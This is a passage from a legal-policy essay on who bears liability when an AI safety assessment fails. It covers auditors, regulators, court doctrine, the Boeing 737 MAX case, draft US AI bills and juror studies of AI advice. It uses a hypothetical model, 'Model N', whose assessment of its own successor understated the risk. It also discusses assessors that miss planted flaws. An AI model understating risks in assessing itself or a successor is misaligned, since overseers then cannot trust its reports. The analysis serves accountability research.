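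There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a portion of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Rechecking would work less well for AI safety, which is harder to measure than pollution, but a state could easily assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

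A safe harbor can also be partial. A law could presume that an audited developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise, or it could protect the developer from state penalties and punitive damages while leaving it liable for compensation. The US Environmental Protection Agency takes an approach like the second when it reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Either version would preserve much of the incentive to be open. The developer should lose the protection if it withheld records or failed to tell the auditor which evidence an AI had written.

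### Protecting small evaluators

If auditors could owe billions, many would leave the field. Section 324A makes no exception for small organizations, and in some states a defendant with a minor share of the fault can owe the whole amount if the others can't pay. Even a 1% share of a $5 billion loss is $50 million, which would bankrupt an evaluator with $10 million. The large accounting firms might be able to bear more risk, but they have less experience testing frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has only about a year and a half to build the expertise that SB 315 requires. If the specialists leave, developers may depend even more on their own AI assessors.

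This is a good argument for capping liability for ordinary negligence, perhaps at several times the audit fee. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company already owes its client no more than €16 million for ordinary negligence. The cap should not cover auditors who knowingly or recklessly say they checked something they didn't. It could be higher for certifiers, whose approval allows a release to go ahead, than for evaluators who publish test results but cannot stop a release.

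If a legislature capped the auditor's liability, most of the compensation would have to come from the developer. If it also gave the developer full immunity, victims would be in much the same position as the women with PIP's implants after PIP went bankrupt, even if the developer could easily afford to pay.

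## Holding the approving regulator to account

Instead of depending on private auditors, a legislature could require a government agency to approve each advanced AI model before its release. But if the agency approved a dangerous model, victims would probably find the agency harder to sue than anyone else involved. Governments have sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue them for damages without their consent. The United States gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the federal government liable for its employees' carelessness much as a private employer would be.

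The consent comes with conditions, which Insurance Journal (2025) describes in a report on claims over the midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. Victims must first file a claim with the agency and give it six months to respond. If they then sue, a judge hears the case without a jury. The act also rules out punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't cover strict liability, so victims always have to prove fault. They can't sue the official personally for carelessness on the job.

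The biggest obstacle is the discretionary function exception. The government keeps its immunity when a claim concerns an official's use of discretion, even if the official used it badly.

### The two-step test

Courts apply the exception using the two-step test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988). A judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed exactly what to do, the exception doesn't apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget.

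Some careless acts fail the second step. The Coast Guard can decide as a matter of policy whether to run a lighthouse, but once it runs one, it can be liable for letting the light go out. Air traffic controllers are in a similar position. In December 2025, the government admitted in court that its negligence had contributed to the Washington collision.

Certifying a product is different. In 1973, a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the victims' families said regulators had certified this type of plane even though the safety rules required a trash bin that could contain a fire and this plane's bin could not. Nothing in the record showed that an inspector had ever looked at the bin.

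In *Varig Airlines*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1984) unanimously rejected their claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had fewer than 400 engineers, and one manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a single new wide-body aircraft. The FAA therefore left manufacturers to make sure that their planes complied, and spot-checked their work. The court held that the agency had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it," and that adopting this system and deciding how far to trust each manufacturer were both policy decisions.

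*Berkovitz* shows when victims can sue the government. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine and became almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required, and had knowingly released a batch that failed its safety standards. The court let the case continue because officials would have had no discretion to do either.

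The court did not decide whether the government can be held liable when officials check a product against the standards and reach the wrong conclusion. The answer depends on whether the check involves policy judgment or only applying objective scientific standards. In 1993, a federal appeals court upheld the government's liability in similar polio cases because regulators had not followed a mandatory standard.

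The U.S. Supreme Court broadened the exception in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Federal regulators had arranged new management for a Texas savings and loan association and advised it on everyday matters, including salary disputes. When the association became insolvent, its largest shareholder sued for $100 million. The court held that the exception covers everyday decisions as well as high-level planning. If the rules give an official discretion, courts presume that the official used it for policy reasons, whatever the official's actual reasons were. An official who approved a model for personal convenience would have the same protection as one who had carefully weighed its benefits. Courts still apply these rulings to aviation. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the exception covered an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

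### A regulator that trusted Model N

Suppose Congress had required a federal license for Model N's successor, and an agency granted one after reading Model N's assessment. Whether the victims could sue would depend mostly on how Congress or the agency had worded the rules.

| What the rules required | What the agency did | Could the victims sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a model if satisfied that it is acceptably safe | Accepted Model N's estimate of 0.1% | Almost certainly not |
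| Rerun the main safety tests before approving a model | Approved the model without rerunning them | Yes |
| Reject a model if its AI assessor missed more than 5% of planted flaws | Miscounted, and accepted an assessor that had missed 12% | Probably |
| Check the developer's evidence "adequately" | Had another AI system read Model N's assessment | Probably not |

Like the FAA in *Varig*, the first agency has limited staff and has decided how much to trust a developer. It would be immune even if no sensible official would have believed an AI system's assessment of its own successor. The second agency broke a mandatory rule, like the vaccine regulators in *Berkovitz*. In the third case, counting missed flaws requires accuracy but no policy judgment. In the fourth, the word "adequately" gives the agency discretion, and choosing to use AI to save staff time looks like a policy decision about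 resources.

Victims who get past the exception must still show that a private person would be liable under state law in the same circumstances. They might have to rely on section 324A, the rule on carelessly performed services meant to protect others. They must also prove that rerunning the tests would probably have stopped the release.

Agencies write many of their own rules, so an agency worried about lawsuits can keep them vague, much as a developer can promise very little in its safety framework. Congress could prevent this by putting the checking rule in the statute, but a statute that named particular tests might soon be out of date. Congress could instead require the agency to publish a checking procedure every year and follow it. The agency would have discretion over what the procedure contained but not over whether to follow it.

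### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, people have been able to sue the central government for negligence since 1947, but Parliament has given some regulators immunity. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, doesn't owe damages for the way it carries out its functions unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. Parliament could protect an AI regulator in the same way.

Without such a clause, people with physical injuries would have a reasonable chance of succeeding in a claim against the regulator. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. A year earlier, in *Reeman v Department of Transport*, the same court had rejected a claim for purely financial loss by the owners of a fishing boat who had relied on a faulty government safety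 certificate.

British claimants can also sue for misfeasance in public office if an official abused their power, either knowing that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm or being recklessly indifferent to both. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, thousands of depositors sued its supervisor, the Bank of England, for misfeasance. The House of Lords allowed a trial, but the claimants gave up in 2005 after almost two years in court. An official who sincerely trusted Model N would not be liable for misfeasance, but one who knew that the law required a human review and gave approval without one, despite expecting harm, might be.

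EU law can require a member state to pay damages for breaking EU rules, but only if those rules give rights to individuals, the breach is serious enough and it directly caused the loss. The first condition can be hard to meet. In *Peter Paul* (2004), depositors at a failed German bank claimed that regulators had supervised it badly. Under German law, those regulators acted only in the public interest and so owed depositors nothing. The EU's top court held that EU banking directives didn't give depositors a right to proper supervision and that Germany could keep its rule.

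Victims of an AI accident would point to *Schmitt*, the breast implant case, in which the EU's Court of Justice said that certification was meant to protect patients. The EU's AI Act also lists protecting health and safety among its aims. But *Schmitt* left the conditions for damages to national law, and the AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release.

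### Whether approval protects the developer

A licensed developer would naturally tell a court that the government had found its model safe. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show that this argument can depend heavily on a single clause in a statute.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full review, a process that took 1,200 hours on average. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The court held that these "requirements" include duties that states enforce through damages claims, so Riegel's claims over the device's design and labeling failed. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law in this way.

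The musician Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but a Vermont jury still awarded her about $7 million. The Supreme Court upheld the award in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) because Congress had not written a clause preempting state lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

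The depth of the review can matter too. The FDA clears many medical devices because they are similar to older ones. At the time of *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), that review took about 20 hours, and the Supreme Court held that the clearance didn't displace ordinary claims about a device's design. If an agency approved an AI model after reading the developer's AI-written assessment, its review would be much closer to the 20-hour one than to the FDA's 1,200-hour review for premarket approval.

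The worst outcome for victims would combine *Varig* with *Riegel*. The regulator would be immune because it had used its discretion, and the developer would be protected because the regulator had approved the model. In the Model N case, people outside the company would bear the whole $5 billion loss. Even a developer that lied to get its license might escape liability. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients can't bring a state-law claim for fraud on the FDA, because punishing such fraud is the FDA's job.

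Congress can keep victims from bearing the losses caused by a regulator's mistake by leaving the developer liable after approval or by paying the victims itself. It chose something close to the second option for childhood vaccines in 1986. Manufacturers are largely safe from lawsuits, but a tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion. A law that gives AI developers the same protection without a fund would leave victims to bear the losses themselves.

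### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX disasters are a good test of these rules because a regulator relied on a safety assessment by the company that built the plane. People wrote that assessment, but they made some of the mistakes an AI assessor might make.

The FAA can let a manufacturer's employees inspect and approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The Points Guy reports that the FAA gave Boeing the authority to certify MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. Later investigations found that Boeing's safety analysis had understated how far the software could move the tail and hadn't properly considered the effects of repeated activation. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

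According to Fortune (2025), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not told key FAA staff about changes to MCAS before the agency certified the plane and decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA approved a short computer course, which saved airlines the cost of simulator training.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX repeatedly. The plane crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people.

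FAA approval did not protect Boeing from the families' claims. Insurance Journal's *Crash Victims' Families Seek Boeing CEO Testimony; Lawmakers Seek FAA Records* (2021) reports that Boeing had by then settled most of the Lion Air cases. Later that year, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian cases (Claims Journal, *Boeing 737 MAX Relatives May Pursue Pain and Suffering Claims*, 2023). In return, the families gave up punitive damages. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family more than $28 million. Because Boeing had accepted liability, the jury didn't have to decide what the company had done wrong. Some families had wanted a trial on that question, partly because it would have given their lawyers more access to Boeing's internal records and its dealings with the FAA (Claims Journal, 2020).

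The criminal case achieved less. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Most of the $2.5 billion settlement went to airlines, while $500 million went to the families and only about $244 million was a criminal penalty. In May 2024, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a plea deal that December, and the department then offered to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that this deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The judge granted the dismissal in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to secure accountability.

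The families appealed. In March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. It refused to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Boeing's directors also paid nothing themselves. Shareholders accused them of failing to monitor safety, and a Delaware judge let the claim proceed in 2021. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million, and later paid $1 million to settle claims that he had misled investors. In March 2025, a judge dismissed a family's suit against Boeing's former chief executives because it didn't include enough facts about what they had known (Chiem,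 2025, *Boeing's Ex-CEOs, Suppliers Escape 737 Max Family's Claims*).

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA on pilot training. They accused him of hiding the changes to MCAS. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had already admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, so it had blamed its employees for conduct that prosecutors could not prove against the one they tried. Forkner appears to fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone.

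The families of the 737 MAX crash victims also tried to hold the FAA liable. MyNorthwest's *Families of Boeing 737 MAX crash victims file new claim against FAA* (2019) describes a notice of claim alleging that the agency had conspired with Boeing and should have grounded the plane after the first crash. FOX 13 Seattle's *New lawsuit alleges collusion between Boeing, FAA before 737 crashes* reports that the claim was for $800 million and was not the first of its kind. No court is known to have ordered the FAA to pay any of the families.

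*Varig* makes that unsurprising. Mark Dombroff, who defended the FAA in that era, told The Points Guy that the ruling applied to the MAX as well. Another aviation lawyer, Mike Danko, cited a 2005 appeals ruling that an agency may choose how to carry out its responsibility but may not abdicate it. *Grounded* (Nunn, 2020) argues more narrowly that the FAA may delegate only to qualified people, and that Boeing's engineers may not have been qualified if the FAA knew commercial pressure was influencing them. This would fit the first step of the test, but the families would have to prove what the FAA knew. The criminal case against Boeing also made the FAA look like a victim of deception, which weakens the argument that it was careless.

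The FAA still lost some of its freedom. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and manufacturer disclosure. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of those certificates.

### The case for immunity and the alternatives to suing

The usual argument for immunity is that elected officials and the agencies they supervise should make policy, rather than judges in damages cases. Liability could also make regulators too cautious. An agency that had to pay for accidents and received none of a model's benefits would refuse even models that did much more good than harm. Regulators already tend to get more blame for a visible disaster than for blocking a useful product.

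Taxpayers would also insure every licensed developer. If the government could owe $5 billion for approving Model N's successor, victims might sue it even when the developer was much more at fault.

These are good reasons to protect difficult judgments, but they don't justify protecting an official who never did the required check. *Berkovitz* draws the line in roughly the right place. Allowing more claims might not make agencies much more careful, because a central Treasury fund, not the agency's own budget, usually pays Tort Claims Act judgments. The better arguments for allowing more claims are that they compensate victims and bring documents to light. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* notes that some members of Congress have proposed making the government liable in more circumstances.

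Inspectors general and legislative committees can also hold a regulator to account. An inspector general can investigate from inside the government, as the Transportation Department's did after the MAX crashes, but can't order anyone to pay. A president can also remove an inspector general who causes trouble. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Transportation Department's. Legislative committees can question officials in public and obtain documents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* used insiders' accounts to examine both the FAA and the industry. Committees can also change the law, which a court in a damages case can't do, but they may lose interest once news coverage fades.

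Public inquiries are often more thorough but can be very slow. Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry reported in 2024 on people who had caught HIV and hepatitis from contaminated blood products, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. The government then set aside £11.8 billion for compensation, but many victims had already died.

A compensation fund is faster if the legislature sets it up before an accident. It could pay victims without making them prove that an official was careless, and an inspector general could separately investigate why the agency had trusted the AI assessor. Together, the fund and the investigation would give victims most of what they could hope to get from suing the regulator, as long as the investigators could see the agency's records and published their findings.

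### The powers Congress is considering

American officials may soon have to answer for more decisions about AI safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

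In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from allowing the release. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them.

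There is a good reason to require a court order, because a government could use an unchecked blocking power to punish a company it disliked. But the draft would probably not have stopped Model N's successor. Although the possible damage was well above $1 billion, a judge might not call a 2% chance of an accident within a year an imminent risk, even if Commerce had known the true figure. Judges are also immune from damages claims over their rulings, so nobody in government would be liable if the court got it wrong.

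Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates criticized it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough." That wording matters to accident victims as well as state regulators because, after *Riegel*, a clause that barred states from imposing "requirements" on frontier AI might also block negligence claims.

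Both proposals would let the government block models without requiring it to approve each one. An official who didn't block a model would almost certainly be immune, since deciding when to intervene is discretionary. That makes it more important to keep the developer liable. Congress could do this with a sentence barring developers from using the government's failure to block a model as a defense.

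## How liability changes the choice to follow or override AI advice

An executive deciding whether to release a model can guess how a court would treat an accident, and that guess may depend on what the AI assessor reported. Suppose the assessor's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe," and the company either releases the model or holds it back.

| AI's verdict | Company's decision | What may go wrong | Who can complain |
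|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Release | An accident | Victims can sue, and the company will point to the verdict |
| "Unsafe" | Release | An accident | Victims can sue, and the warning is their best evidence |
| "Safe" | Hold | A needless delay | Usually nobody in court |
| "Unsafe" | Hold | A needless delay, if the warning was wrong | Usually nobody, and nobody may ever find out |

Needless delay mostly hurts people who don't know they would have benefited from the model. Investors may object, but the business judgment rule leaves them few grounds to sue. A customer whose contract promised the model by a certain date might have a claim, but almost no one else would.

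### The same risk, released once and held once

Suppose that releasing a model has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident. Being found at fault would cost the company $100 million, and holding the model back would cost the company $2 million. After an accident, courts find fault 30% of the time if the assessor had approved the release and 80% of the time if it had warned against it.

The expected penalty for releasing the model is then $1.2 million after an approval (4% × 30% × $100 million) and $3.2 million after a warning. A company that cares only about money releases the model in the first case and holds it in the second, although the risk is 4% in both.

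A good assessor's verdict would also change the company's estimate of the risk. If an approval meant the real risk was 1%, releasing the model might well be sensible. The example leaves this out because the legal effect exists even if the verdict is uninformative.

If the accident would do $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $4 million. Unless the delay is costly to other people, the company should hold the model in both cases. Under strict liability it would hold the model, because it would expect to pay $4 million whatever the assessor had reported. Under negligence, its decision changes when the chance that a court finds it at fault crosses 50%, so it matters a lot whether AI advice moves that chance above or below 50%.

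### How mock jurors treat AI advice

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through eight scenarios that varied whether an AI system recommended standard treatment, whether it was right and whether the doctor followed it. They concluded that a doctor would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and this injured the patient. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they therefore thought doctors were safest using AI to confirm what they already planned to do, which limits its use in improving care. Gerke still gave that advice in an October 2025 interview with Medical Economics, but expected jurors to become more sympathetic to doctors who follow AI.

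Jurors may already have been more sympathetic than the scheme assumed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

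| AI's recommendation | Doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Participants judged doctors more favorably both for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they judged doctors who followed it no more harshly than doctors who rejected it. The German doctors' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These doctors could later serve as such experts, and they gave AI advice at least as much weight as the American public did.

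Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the advantage of following standard advice over rejecting it fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Every patient also came to harm, so the doctors who followed the AI had followed bad advice, while those who rejected it had rejected advice that would have helped. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the apparent respect for AI.

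A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* comes closer to the choice between "safe" and "unsafe." Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had missed it too, and others that the AI had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

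| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Ignoring an AI warning clearly hurt the radiologist. The AI's agreement with the radiologist gave little protection by itself, since the fall from 56.3% to 50% could easily be due to chance. Agreement helped much more when participants also learned that the AI's all-clears were rarely wrong.

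These figures can replace the invented ones in the release example. A 72.9% chance of being found at fault makes the expected penalty after a warning $2.9 million, so the company still holds the model back. The expected penalty is about $1.4 million after an approval with a reassuring error rate, so the company releases the model. It is exactly $2 million, the break-even point, after an approval without an error rate. The substitution is rough because the participants didn't hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, and most real cases settle.

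The same effects appear outside medicine and with real money at stake. In an experiment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.34 on those whom an adviser had encouraged to be selfish, and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was a human or an AI. So the protection from following advice may have little to do with AI in particular, and a company might get similar protection from a human consultant.

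### What doesn't carry over from a doctor to a company

The cancer doctor used an approved tool that the hospital routinely supplied. Model N's developer built its own assessor, chose the questions and could rerun the assessment if it disliked the answer. Jurors would probably sympathize less with a company that relied on its own tool. The doctor could also point to a standard dose, while AI developers have no equally settled standard of care.

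Doctors can harm a patient by doing too much or too little, so a patient may be able to sue over either mistake. But a company that holds back an AI model is seldom sued for it. Radiologists also read enough scans to reveal an AI's error rates, while accidents with advanced AI models are too rare to reveal them.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. But the paper's own experiment suggests that a company can benefit when jurors see its AI as a separate culprit.

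Researchers asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI itself. They then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the share assigned to the victim or the AI's user went up.

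Some of that is arithmetic, because removing the AI raises everyone else's share if a participant keeps the remaining shares in the same proportions. Even allowing for this, participants assigned extra fault to the victim or the user in 27% of the answers. For example, two participants both gave the company 40% and the AI 15%. After the AI was removed, one raised the company's share to 55%, while the other cut it to 30% and blamed the victim and the user more.

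The bystanders in the Model N accident could hardly be at fault, but someone using the new model might be. California's AB 316 bars a company from using its AI's autonomy as a defense, but jurors could still consider it. A judge could tell them at the start that the company is responsible for any fault they would otherwise assign to its AI, much as an employer is responsible for its staff. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest making careless deployers and users each liable for the victim's full compensation, so that it matters less how jurors divide the fault between them.

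### Dividing liability between the AI's maker and its user

If a developer buys its assessor from another company, the law also has to divide the loss between them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to study how to do this in their working paper, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

In the model, a user chooses between a safe option, which pays nothing, and a risky one, which pays well but may injure strangers. An AI advises on whether the risky option will do harm. The AI's reliability is the probability that its information is sound. When the information is unsound, the AI guesses and is right half the time. The user can pay to check the advice, and the check usually exposes unsound information.

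The values that De Chiara and colleagues use for one of their graphs show how this works. The risky option pays 4 and has a 30% chance of doing 20 of harm, which would also cost the user 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches unsound information 80% of the time. Suppose the AI's reliability is 80%, so that its advice is right 90% of the time. If it recommends the risky option, the chance of harm falls from 30% to about 4.5%. The user's expected payoff is then:

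| Who compensates the victims | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 2.91 | 3.10 |
| The AI's maker | 3.82 | 3.28 |

Users check AI advice only when they, rather than the maker, have to pay for the harm. Once reliability rises above about 89%, even liable users stop checking, which is efficient because checking then costs more than it saves.

But if the user pays all the damages, the maker has no reason to improve the AI beyond the generally available technology. Buyers can't see how much the maker has spent on accuracy, so it can't recover the money by charging more, and avoiding damages would be its only reason to spend it. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can be the better rule only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and that the maker should be liable once AI is accurate enough that checking wastes money.

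Better checking by users can also make the AI less reliable, because a liable maker that can count on them to catch mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Each extra percentage point of reliability saves the maker 0.03 in expected damages if the user doesn't check, but only 0.006 if the user does.

Sharing liability between the maker and the user gives each part of the incentive. Making the maker liable only if the user checked produces more checking, but some of it is pointless because users do it only to shift liability to the maker. Courts would also have to tell real checks from token ones. These results all assume that both sides can pay, and De Chiara and colleagues say the best rule would change if either couldn't.

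Model N's developer both made and used the assessor, so it bears all the liability and has reason both to improve Model N and to check it. The split of liability matters when the assessor comes from a supplier, because a contract that caps what the supplier owes leaves nearly all the liability with the user. A developer buying under such a contract should insist on seeing the assessor's measured miss rate first, since the supplier has little other reason to reduce it.

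### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025 to move liability further toward professional users. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil claims over its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Its findings mention healthcare, law and finance.

To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the system, and a model specification. It would also have to tell professionals about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained why. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. If it missed an update, it could lose immunity for later harm that the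 lapse caused. The immunity would override state law but wouldn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

The disclosure rules are the best part of the bill. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, user liability works well if buyers can see how accurate the AI is, because the maker can then charge for accuracy. But a model card may not show buyers how accurate the AI is. Developers would choose many of their own tests, and the bill requires only that they follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as their peers. A doctor or lawyer also can't easily check how a system performs on unusual cases, and may not have enough money or insurance to compensate the victims of a large accident.

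The bill wouldn't protect the developer in the Model N case, because an executive approving a release isn't a professional serving a client. It might matter for outside audits. If an accounting firm used another company's AI to examine a developer's safety records, that company could claim immunity for a careless error. Together with a cap on the auditor's liability, this immunity would leave less money for victims and give the company less reason to make its AI accurate.

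### Approval as a shield

If an AI's approval protects a company in court, the company has a reason to get that approval even if it is uninformative. If an AI assessor calls a borderline model "safe" 60% of the time and its runs are independent, a company that runs the assessor three times has a 94% chance of getting at least one approval to show a court. Companies should therefore have to keep the results of every run, and courts should treat a missing result as suspicious.

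Error rates can mislead too. In the radiology experiment, participants became much more lenient when they heard that only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong. But if 2 in every 100 models are dangerous, an assessor that approves every model is wrong in only 2% of its approvals, even though it misses every dangerous one. A court should ask instead what share of dangerous models the assessor catches.

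Strict liability would remove any legal protection a developer gets from following an AI assessor's advice. Where negligence remains the rule, that protection should be only as strong as the evidence that the assessor works.

### Holding back defensively

A company can also make the opposite mistake and hold back a good model because releasing it would look bad in court. In the earlier example, suppose a delay costs the company $2 million and its users $5 million. The $7 million total is more than the $4 million in expected harm, so the company should release the model. After a warning, though, it holds the model back because the $3.2 million penalty is larger than its own $2 million cost. It may even override a "safe" verdict and hold the model back if it expects an unusually hostile jury.

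Radiologists face similar pressure. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the *NEJM AI* study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with an AI can have such serious consequences for radiologists that patients end up with unnecessary scans and tests.

Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms would help, as it did in the brain bleed case. It also matters whether the person reviews the case before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment published in March 2026, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had caught. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

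A developer could copy this by having staff record their own risk estimates before seeing the assessor's verdict. If they then override a warning, they should have to write down why they think the warning is wrong.

But the radiologist in the experiment missed the bleed both times, so the extra reading swayed jurors without helping the patient. A company could likewise have its staff write "low risk" on every form just to sway jurors. Courts should look at what the staff examined and how often their first estimates differed from the AI's.

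Users who lose out from a delay still have no one to sue. A limited release to closely monitored users would at least reduce their losses and might show whether the warning was right.

### Never asking for an assessment

A company can avoid an awkward warning by not asking for an assessment. Tobia and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this works, because every doctor in it had received AI advice.

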